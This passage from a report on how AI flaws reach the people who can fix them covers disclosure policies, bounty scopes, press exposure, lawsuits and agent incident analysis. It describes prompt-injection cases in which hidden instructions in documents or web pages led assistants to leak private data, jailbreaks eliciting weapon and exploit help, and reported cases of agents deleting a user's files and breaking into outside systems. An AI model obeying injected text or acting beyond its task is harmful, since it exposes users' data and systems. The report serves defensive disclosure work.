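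A strict 90-day deadline would have run out in April or on 1 May, before Microsoft had a complete patch, but Aim chose to wait. Gruss believed other companies' agents could have the same weakness, because they also process trusted instructions and untrusted text together. Aim was counting on publication to alert those companies, so they heard nothing from it during the months Microsoft spent fixing its own product.

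### Why model behaviour is harder to report and fix

Any security team would recognise a data leak as a vulnerability, but it is less clear what the team should do about a chatbot that encourages a delusion, because there is no single faulty line of code to correct. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, therefore separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. A problem can count as a security vulnerability only if it has a specific, feasible technical fix, and most of the problems Transluce finds are behavioural.

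These flaws are also hard to confirm because an attack may work only some of the time. Suppose hidden instructions on a web page take control of an AI agent in one attempt out of ten. An engineer who tries the attack five times has a 59% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9⁵), but an attacker who reaches 1,000 agents can expect to control about 100 of them. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, accepts such attacks only if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). This rule saves staff from investigating flukes, but it would exclude the attack in this example.

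A behavioural flaw often affects several developers' models, because the developers train them in similar ways. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to tell a dozen organisations about a flaw. The reports also may not reach the people who train the models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, had to approach personal contacts at AI companies to get attention for their findings, and most researchers have no such contacts.

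### What 264 companies accept

In September 2025, Piao, Li and Woods published *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of how AI companies receive such reports. They took 264 companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They then recorded which AI flaws each policy accepted or excluded, and used archived copies to see when the policies changed.

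They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and the rest offered little more than a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Companies that provide models, including the developers of the best-known chatbots, did better than average. Only 8% of them lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms.

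Policies that mentioned AI flaws tended to accept those that resembled ordinary security problems:

| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden or hostile instructions (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting round a model's safeguards (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
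| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues divide the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies explain how to report AI flaws, though eight of them only direct people to a separate channel. The 115 "silent" companies have a channel but have not updated their policies for AI. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", but only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports, while the other 96 have no channel for any kind of flaw. Silent companies may still accept AI reports. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had fixed some AI flaws even though its policy did not mention them.

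The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and with 260 academic articles. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. The academic articles, like the policies, concentrated on technical attacks. Companies were often slow to follow the research. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copied a model. The first policies to invite reports of such attacks came from Google and Microsoft in 2023.

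The mismatch is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The incident database relies heavily on news stories, which are more likely to cover an offensive reply than a security flaw that a company fixed quietly. The articles came from security conferences, which usually focus on technical attacks. Companies may also have dealt with AI flaws under general policies, or through private programmes and internal tests that outsiders cannot see.

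### A report closed in an hour

A scope rule can stop a report before anyone considers how serious it is. On 25 October 2025, the researcher Rehberger told Anthropic that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude send a user's private data to an attacker. He submitted the report through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for companies. According to *Claude Pirate*, his account on Embrace The Red, Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope because it concerned model safety.

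Rehberger disagreed, arguing that safety protects people from accidents while security protects them from adversaries. SecurityWeek reports that after he published his findings, Anthropic told him that flaws of this kind were in scope. In an update on 30 October, he added that Anthropic blamed a "process hiccup". The leak could be described as a model following the wrong instructions or as software sending data to a stranger. The person who closed the report chose the description that the policy excluded, and Anthropic reversed the decision only after Rehberger published.

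The reversal did not remove the weakness from every Anthropic product. In January 2026, another group demonstrated a very similar leak in a newer product, Claude Cowork (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*).

In Piao and colleagues' study, companies gave several reasons for excluding flaws in a model's behaviour. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch such flaws directly. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Checking whether a flaw affects other users is sensible for a security team, whose job is to stop one person from attacking another, but it works badly when the user is the one in danger, as in the conversations about suicide and delusions described earlier, or when the user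 wants help to hurt someone else.

A wide scope also brings in more reports, many of them worthless. disclose.io's weekly bulletin, *Policy Pulse* (2026), reports that only one of the five vulnerabilities an Anthropic model identified in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was valid. Five is a tiny sample, but a company that receives thousands of AI-written reports has to pay someone to check them. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 allows staff to close false or theoretical reports written by AI and requires a working demonstration with every submission.

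The same policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from the bounty and gives a separate email address for them. xAI (now SpaceXAI) also asked researchers to report model problems to a separate address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to it about a technique that had made the company's model explain how to build a chemical weapon. He attached redacted screenshots and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may fear creating a record that could later help people sue them. If that was xAI's reason, its silence was closer to a deliberate choice than to disorganisation, but nobody has published evidence of what happened to the email.

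### Disagreement about how serious a flaw is

By contrast, a report about Claude Fable 5 reached the top of the US government within days. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call arranged to discuss something else.

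Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a related model, and did not explain the threat. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5.30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

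Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much less alarming account of the flaw. It reports that the jailbreak led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

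If Anthropic is right, officials gave the report too much weight. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that officials also had no agreed scale for judging the finding, and it has started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

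The repair took less than three weeks, which suggests that companies can fix a model's behaviour quickly. But the classifier blocks only one technique and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

### A standard report, wider programmes and a forwarding centre

In a talk titled *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre says that people who find a flaw in a model tend to keep quiet, email one company or post it on social media, and he discusses how to improve on all three. The paper of the same name behind the talk (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 authors from fields including security, law and machine learning, and makes three proposals.

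*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, proposes that researchers fill in a standard report with the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, which policies it violates, and tags to help with triage. For a flaw in a model's replies, the researcher would also measure how often the bad reply appears. An engineer who tries the prompt five times and sees nothing wrong would then know whether that result was surprising.

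Developers would also run disclosure programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Many companies' terms of service prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, which researchers may need to test a model. Stanford HAI adds that researchers should also be protected from punitive account bans, since they cannot continue testing a model if they lose access to it.

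The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center that would forward each report to every affected organisation, including developers, companies that build on their models, and government agencies. It would give them a set period to fix the problem before publication and consider requests for more time. Through such a centre, Aim could have alerted other makers of AI agents in January 2025 without telling the public.

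The proposals mainly address missing and filtered feedback. They would help less when a company receives a clear report but misjudges its importance, and none would force a company to act. A central store of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers. The paper's contributors included people from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, bounty platforms that would gain business if developers followed the advice. But they also included people from Google and Microsoft, which would have to handle the reports.

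### What companies had adopted by late 2026

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a working demonstration of the standard report. It first compares 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports. Most ask for the model's name but not for details such as its version or whether the person used it through a website or another company's product. The paper's own form, also called FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and suggests which organisations should receive the report.

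The team consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But when it launched the FLARE-AI form on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Disclosure programmes have widened unevenly. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts some problems that are not security vulnerabilities, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, which could prevent a mistake like the one made with Rehberger's report. For other flaws that could harm users, OpenAI decides case by case and looks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who had noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 might have struggled to meet that condition, because OpenAI traced the fault to several changes acting together.

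OpenAI and Anthropic pay selected researchers for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI has made its biology bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants in both companies' programmes must sign confidentiality agreements, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue may prevent participants from warning other developers about the same flaw. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It requires no confidentiality agreement and explicitly allows participants to tell other companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes in August 2026.

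Legal protection for researchers has also improved, mostly through companies' own promises. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor in 67% of policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that companies adopting it promise to waive some of their terms of service, not to sue researchers, and to support them if someone else does. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests a product built on another company's model may need permission from both companies.

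The company often decides whether a researcher has earned this protection. Under its bounty policy, Anthropic judges whether a researcher acted in good faith. It also asks researchers not to publish until it confirms in writing that they may, and the policy gives no deadline for that confirmation apart from a link to HackerOne's general guidelines. Anthropic's own researchers give other organisations 30 or 45 days. Governments could provide protection that does not depend on a company's goodwill. In September 2026, American researchers were seeking to renew a copyright exemption for good-faith security research, and the House of Lords had yet to debate a proposed review of British computer misuse law.

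Nobody had set up the full coordination centre. FLARE-AI can route reports to CERT/CC, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement that lets members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share information about flaws. An alliance of more than 120 other organisations drafted a confidential exchange for AI security incidents in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined by then (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

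Private warnings can reach several developers without such a centre if the sender already works with all of them. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests. Irregular considered the breaches a single issue, but the four companies announced them separately over seven weeks, with Google last.

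Flaws spread across many smaller companies are harder to resolve. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports on flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other programs. By 25 November, fixes were available for the five vulnerabilities that researchers at Alt Security had publicly identified, but not for many of the dozens they had reported privately. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, or the researchers may have held back those findings until fixes were ready.

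## Press coverage, public posts and lawsuits

People who get no answer to a private report can post about the problem, tell a journalist or sue the company. Journalists also uncover problems that nobody has reported. Publicity has sometimes led a company to act within days after months of private warnings had failed to, but it usually comes after the harm has spread.

### Why publicity works

Before publishing a damaging story, a journalist normally emails the company's press office with questions and a deadline. To get the facts for a reply, the press office asks the product team and the lawyers, and it warns an executive if the story looks serious. Within a day or two, a problem that might have waited weeks in a support queue can therefore reach someone with the authority to fix it. After publication, customers, investors and politicians know about the problem too, and each day without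 a fix may bring another story. The company cannot close the matter by marking it out of scope, as it could with a user's report.

A company's press officers try to protect its reputation, and its lawyers try to limit its liability. By the time a story reaches the product team, the team may be asked only to respond to one embarrassing example, and the quickest response is often to block it. The team also needs to know how many other users have the same problem.

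### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tried nearly every private channel before he went public with his complaint about Copilot Designer, an image generator that Microsoft built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Jones did not work on the product and tested it in his spare time. A complaint about a chatbot could have taken the same path.

On 1 December 2023, Jones told his managers that he had found a way round DALL-E 3's safeguards, and they asked him to report it to Microsoft's internal security system as well. GeekWire quotes the security team's reply from that day, which said that the team monitored Microsoft's network and accounts, that his report seemed to affect neither, and that he should try OpenAI's website. The team then closed the case. Jones wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn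 asking OpenAI's board to suspend the model. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain why by email. Jones deleted it but received no explanation.

Microsoft and OpenAI told GeekWire that they had investigated his technique and that it did not get past their filters. Microsoft added that a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI. If the companies are right, the security team closed a mistaken report, but the reply gives no sign that anyone had tested the technique first.

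Jones also got disturbing images without using any special technique. When he typed only "car accident", Designer produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. He reported several such problems to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which took reports through an email address that went to five people and did not give him a tracking number. In his letter to Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), Jones recalls a senior leader for Designer telling him that the office did not forward reports about Designer to its team. If so, this was filtered feedback. Microsoft said that it had robust internal reporting channels.

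Microsoft changed Designer twice after press coverage. In late January 2024, fake nude images of Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter). 404 Media traced them to online groups that used Designer (*Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*), and Microsoft told the outlet that it was investigating and taking action. By 29 January, Microsoft had strengthened its prompt filters, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). When an NBC interviewer asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the images, he replied that "we have to act".

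Jones quoted those words on 14 February in an internal post asking Microsoft to withdraw Designer temporarily. The post received more than 70,000 views. It listed the prompt "pro choice", which produced alarming images, and another that produced images of teenagers with assault rifles. On 6 March he wrote to the board and to the Federal Trade Commission, and his complaints reached the national press. Two days later, The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that Designer now blocked both prompts.

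The January change was clearly a response to the news, but the link is less certain in March. In a statement reproduced by Neowin, Microsoft said only that it was continuously monitoring and adjusting its filters. The timing still suggests that publicity mattered, because Jones had described the same prompts to thousands of colleagues three weeks earlier. The repair was also narrow, as Designer still produced images of violent car crashes and copyrighted Disney characters, which Jones had also complained about.

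### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a Meta document he had obtained, which ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable. It allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's own checks could hardly have caught this problem, because the company had told its staff that such conversations were acceptable.

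According to Global News, which carried the Reuters story, Reuters sent Meta questions in early August, and Meta then removed the passages in its rules that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. The story appeared on 14 August. The next day, US senator Hawley (2025) complained in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* that Meta had retracted the rules only after they came to light, and demanded that the company preserve its records.

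The link to the press is better documented here than at Microsoft, because Meta said it removed the passages after receiving the questions. But removing a passage from the rules does not change a model that has already learned from them, so the company would still have to change the chatbots and check that they behaved differently.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. A reviewer who found a chatbot flirting with a child and checked the conversation against the rules would have passed it. More reports of such conversations would not have helped if staff judged them all against the same document. In STAMP's terms, the fault was in the control algorithm (the rules for choosing an action) as well as in any feedback. After Horwitz's story, Meta had to defend the rules to people who had not approved them.

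### Grok's images on X

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which has an account on Musk's social network, X. Users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Warnings came long before the scandal of January 2026. The dates below come mainly from Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), the Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, and Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator.

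| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | A worker on Grok's image generator often sees requests to undress people and estimates that Grok obeys about 90% of them |
| June 2025 | Users complain publicly, and one post gets more than 27 million views |
| August 2025 | Civil society and child safety groups warn of a "torrent" of non-consensual deepfakes |
| December 2025 | xAI builds its image-editing tools into X |
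| 2 January 2026 | Reuters reports the flood of images, and French ministers report X to prosecutors |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X |
| About 8 January | Grok begins to limit image generation and editing to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that it has stopped the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothes |

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety staff at X had also repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children and celebrities. Two said that X's safety teams had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X looked for child abuse images mainly by comparing pictures with a database of known ones, which does not recognise new images made by Grok. Feedback was therefore missing in one place and probably filtered in another.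 If the managers understood the warnings, they knowingly failed to act. xAI and X did not answer the Post's detailed questions.

Publicity alone had not stopped xAI from expanding the feature, which it did six months after a complaint that millions of people had seen. By January the problem was far larger. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. At that average rate, Grok would have produced more than 1.6 million in the six days between the Reuters story and the first restriction. Fortune (2026) reports that by 6 January officials in several countries had also condemned X or called for investigations.

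Pressure from governments probably influenced xAI more than the articles did. The company replied "Legacy Media Lies" to Reuters, which the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) describes as an automatic reply, so perhaps nobody there saw the questions. Musk posted laughing emojis about some of the pictures. But governments were reacting to published reports, so journalists had an indirect effect. These are inferences from timing, because xAI has not published its reasons. Ofcom also refused a freedom of information request about X's response to its enquiries, citing an absolute legal exemption.

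The attention also brought Grok more users. Its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, and Musk boasted about its position in the app stores. A company has less reason to respond quickly to a scandal when it gains users from it.

X's changes improved the publicly visible part of the product. Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that, in tests after the announcement, Grok's public account no longer produced sexualized images in the same volume. The separate Grok chatbot still made them, even after reporters warned it that the pictures would humiliate the person shown. Five months after the January changes, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit images still on xAI's platform.

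Ofcom's powers had a similar gap. It could investigate images shared on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone chatbot. X did alter its systems after Ofcom's investigation found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on the site. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that, from October, Ofcom was concentrating on illegal content and on how X handles reports and complaints. The result may show what happened to complaints users sent before January.

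### What it costs to complain in public

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, found on New Year's Day that X users were asking Grok to undress her in a photograph. Grok generated the images. When she protested on X, other users asked it for more explicit pictures of her. A private complaint would not have prompted those requests, but it might not have worked either. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Elon Musk, said that her own complaints to X staff "went nowhere".

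Some victims will stay silent after seeing what happened to someone who spoke out. Journalists then hear mostly from people who can bear the attention, or who think they have nothing left to lose. The number of public complaints may fall while the abuse grows.

Public posts can also make it seem that a company has responded when it has not. In early January, people circulated an apology generated by Grok for an image of two young girls, which said that xAI was reviewing the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that a user had prompted Grok to write the apology, and that xAI had been silent for days. Someone who took the apology for a company statement could have believed that the complaint had reached xAI, just as the ChatGPT user in Pennsylvania believed a complaint had reached support when the chatbot claimed to have contacted them.

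### What lawsuits reveal and discourage

A lawsuit is usually too slow to prompt the first repair. On 3 January 2026, a woman in South Carolina discovered that Grok had altered her photograph to show her in a bikini. She became the lead plaintiff in a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) dates the suit to 23 January. X had announced its main restriction nine days earlier, so the filing could not have prompted it, though the company may have been trying to limit the damages it would have to pay.

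Six months later the court was still dealing with preliminary questions. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes xAI's attempt to pause the case while the company tried to move it to Texas. xAI also wanted the plaintiffs' real names, but on 30 July a judge refused that request, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, 2026).

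A lawsuit can reach evidence that a journalist may never see. During discovery, a stage of American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The complaint against xAI alleges that the company knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). The messages that X's safety teams reportedly sent to management would directly test that claim. Internal messages could also show who recommended what before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and whether anyone at OpenAI saw the flags on Adam Raine's account. The public may still not learn the answers, because a judge can seal documents and the parties can settle before a trial.

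Discovery also gives companies a reason not to put warnings in writing. If an engineer emails a manager that a new feature will produce sexual images of children, the email is a useful warning but also evidence that the company knew. A cautious lawyer might prefer the engineer to phone, or to send the warning to the legal department, because American law protects many requests for legal advice from discovery. But a phone call leaves no record for other engineers to find, and a warning sent to the lawyers may never reach the people who could fix the product.

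It is unknown how often AI companies avoid or suppress warnings for legal reasons. Microsoft's lawyers suppressed a warning that Jones, an employee, had already published, but his experience does not show why. The law also gives companies some reason to accept reports, because a court can find a company negligent if it should have known about a danger. Avoiding reports is therefore not a complete defence. A written warning can even help a company in court if the company fixed the problem promptly, though it is most damaging if the company read it and did nothing.

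### Finding harms that do not make the news

Journalists need a striking picture, a leaked document or a person with a story to tell. If a chatbot's mistakes about tax cost 200,000 people $30 each, the total loss is $6 million, but none of them has lost enough to interest a newspaper, and many will never notice the error.

Some people do mention smaller problems online, and Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, tried to collect such accounts automatically. The researchers, who all worked at Google or were student researchers there, used posts from Reddit, a site divided into thousands of discussion forums. They first looked for the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then gathered 5.7 million posts written in those forums between January 2025 and June 2026, leaving out comments.

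A Google language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, did most of the sorting:

1. It selected 575,000 posts that seemed to describe harm from AI or serious distress about it.
2. It labelled each post with details such as who suffered the harm and how serious the writer thought it was, then wrote a short summary.
3. It extracted 1.6 million short descriptions of problems and merged them in batches until 43,000 remained.
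4. It arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without using an existing list of AI risks.
5. It went back to the full posts and assigned each to the categories that fitted.

The researchers checked samples by hand at several stages. They judged 93% of the summaries factual and found that 96% included the main harm. In a sample of 60 posts, 89% of the assigned categories were right, although the two checkers agreed only about 72% of the time before discussing their differences.

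The first filter was less precise. About 30% of the posts it kept did not describe AI harm, which would be more than 170,000 posts across the whole collection. The researchers accepted this to miss fewer real cases, and they report that the filter caught 97% of them. But they calculated that figure from a sample of 50 kept posts and 50 rejected ones, while the full collection had about nine rejected posts for every one kept. Judging by the reported figures, one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. If the same share, 2%, applies to the roughly 5.1 million posts the filter rejected, it missed about 100,000 real cases and caught closer to 80%. This estimate rests on a single post, so the true figure could be well above or below 80%.

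The posts revealed several problems that seldom produce a dramatic news story. Delivery drivers complained about unpredictable pay set by algorithms, and office workers complained about managers who ordered them to use AI without helping them do it. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over a chatbot companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. The number of these posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model.

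Complaints about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026. In one Reddit post, a user described returning to their computer to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. OpenAI investigated similar losses in July 2026, after the period covered by the paper that cites the post. The paper does not name the product, so the agent may have been another company's, but a developer that searched for such posts could have tested its own agent for the same fault.

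Rowe and colleagues argue that their method can cut the time to detect a new harm from months to days. The grief posts appeared within days of the changes at OpenAI, but the researchers analysed them afterwards, when they already knew what OpenAI had done. Nobody has yet shown that a product team using the method would notice an unknown problem sooner, or fix it. The team would also have to find the important posts among many routine ones, since 45% of the collection fell into a category for user frustration.

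Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and better educated than the general public. Over 70% of the posts described harm to the writer, so harm to other people or to society is harder to find. The choice of forums may exaggerate how quickly complaints grew, because the researchers picked forums where AI harm was a common subject at the end of the period. They would have left out a forum that was full of complaints in early 2025 but had since gone quiet.

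The same software can sort support tickets and app reviews, so a company could use it to look for patterns in complaints it already has. At Microsoft in 2024, for example, it might have grouped Jones's reports with those of Josh McDuffie, an artist who had told the company for weeks that he could make Designer produce mutilated heads of well-known politicians. The Decoder reports that McDuffie received no reply.

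## Agents and products built on another company's model

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, ran ChatGPT and received its users' complaints, so a report could pass within one company to the people who retrained the model. Many businesses rent a model from a developer and build their own chatbot or AI agent on it. When such a product harms someone, the complaint goes to the business, which cannot retrain the model. The developer can, but it sees the complaint only if the business passes it on.

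Agents operate other software, so they can also harm people who have never dealt with either company. A website owner may notice a strange login or missing files without knowing that an AI agent was responsible, let alone whose agent it was.

### Why complaints stop at the deployer

Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that when an AI product is assembled from several companies' parts, each company can generally see and control only the parts it manages. They imagine an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's classifier labels the result a mental health crisis, and a third party's model drafts a reply. The employee's moment of stress is now a formal case in the employer's files. The employee would complain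 to the employer, whose staff might check the part they run and find nothing wrong with it.

A deployer also has little reason to forward a complaint once it has found a workaround. Suppose 200 companies build on the same model, and a fault in it causes two complaints a month at each, few enough to look like bad luck. A company that investigates may add a line to its system prompt and not report the fault, leaving the other 199 with the same problem. If companies forward one complaint in 20, the developer receives 20 of the 400 complaints each month, about different products with different prompts.

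*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. It adds that established high-risk industries collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. For example, a company whose agent almost deletes a customer's files may not tell anyone outside the company.

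### What must travel with a report

A developer that does receive a forwarded complaint has to work out whether the model, the deployer's software or the situation caused the trouble. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for this, based on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They look for three types of cause:

- System factors are design choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that connects the model to users and tools.
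- Contextual factors belong to the particular job: the task, the tools and the information available to the agent.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in the agent's work. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. The label does not imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

One incident can involve a contextual factor, a system factor, and a cognitive error. Suppose hidden instructions on a web page lead an agent to send out private data. The page is the contextual factor, the filter that let the instructions through is the system factor, and the agent's failure to tell those instructions from the user's request is the cognitive error. To address these, the deployer can block the page, whoever runs the filter can improve it, and the developer can retrain the model.

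Investigators need records to tell these causes apart, but an ordinary complaint includes few. Ezell and colleagues separate what should go into a report from what companies should keep in case someone investigates.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Model and product | Exact versions, harmless settings, links to public documentation | Training details, test results, a log of changes |
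| Prompts and actions | Extracts without private details | Complete inputs, outputs and reasoning, with times and session identifiers |
| Tools | Names, versions, what each tool let the agent do, what access it required | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, any errors, how the agent got access |

The tool records matter most when the model is working properly. In one of the paper's examples, a customer support agent looks up each customer's past orders in another program. That program limits how many requests it accepts, so the agent sometimes gets no data and gives generic advice instead. When a customer complains about the advice, the deployer can see from the tool's error messages that it needs to raise the limit. Without those messages, the developer's engineers would test the model, find nothing wrong and close the ticket.

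An agent's permissions can also change the diagnosis of an incident. An agent that deletes the wrong file may have made a small mistake, but if it could reach every file on the computer when the task needed only one folder, the deployer needs to fix that access whatever the developer does. Sometimes only the user knows which accounts and permissions the agent had, so Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to volunteer these details.

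Complete logs contain a lot of private information, and companies keep them for a limited time. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no storage. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that a company can extend after an incident, and longer storage for risky uses such as financial decisions.

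The framework was tried on the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that Aim Security reported in 2025. Microsoft had not published its logs, so the analysts could not tell whether Copilot failed to recognise the hidden commands as hostile or recognised them and obeyed anyway. These faults would need different training. The framework is meant to explain why an agent failed, so an investigator would need something like CAST to find out why a complaint about the agent stalled between two companies.

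### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal, gives the dates of one complaint to a deployer. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

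Relying on that answer, Moffatt bought tickets, applied for the reduction on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline that winter. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

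The ruling does not show whether Air Canada made the correction. The last evidence about the chatbot is a note, and it is unclear whether anyone read it. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, which returned most of the money, but did not order any change to the chatbot.

The screenshot seems to have been decisive. Moffatt sent it 86 days after the conversation. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost its own copy eight weeks earlier, and without the screenshot the case would have been Moffatt's word against the airline's.

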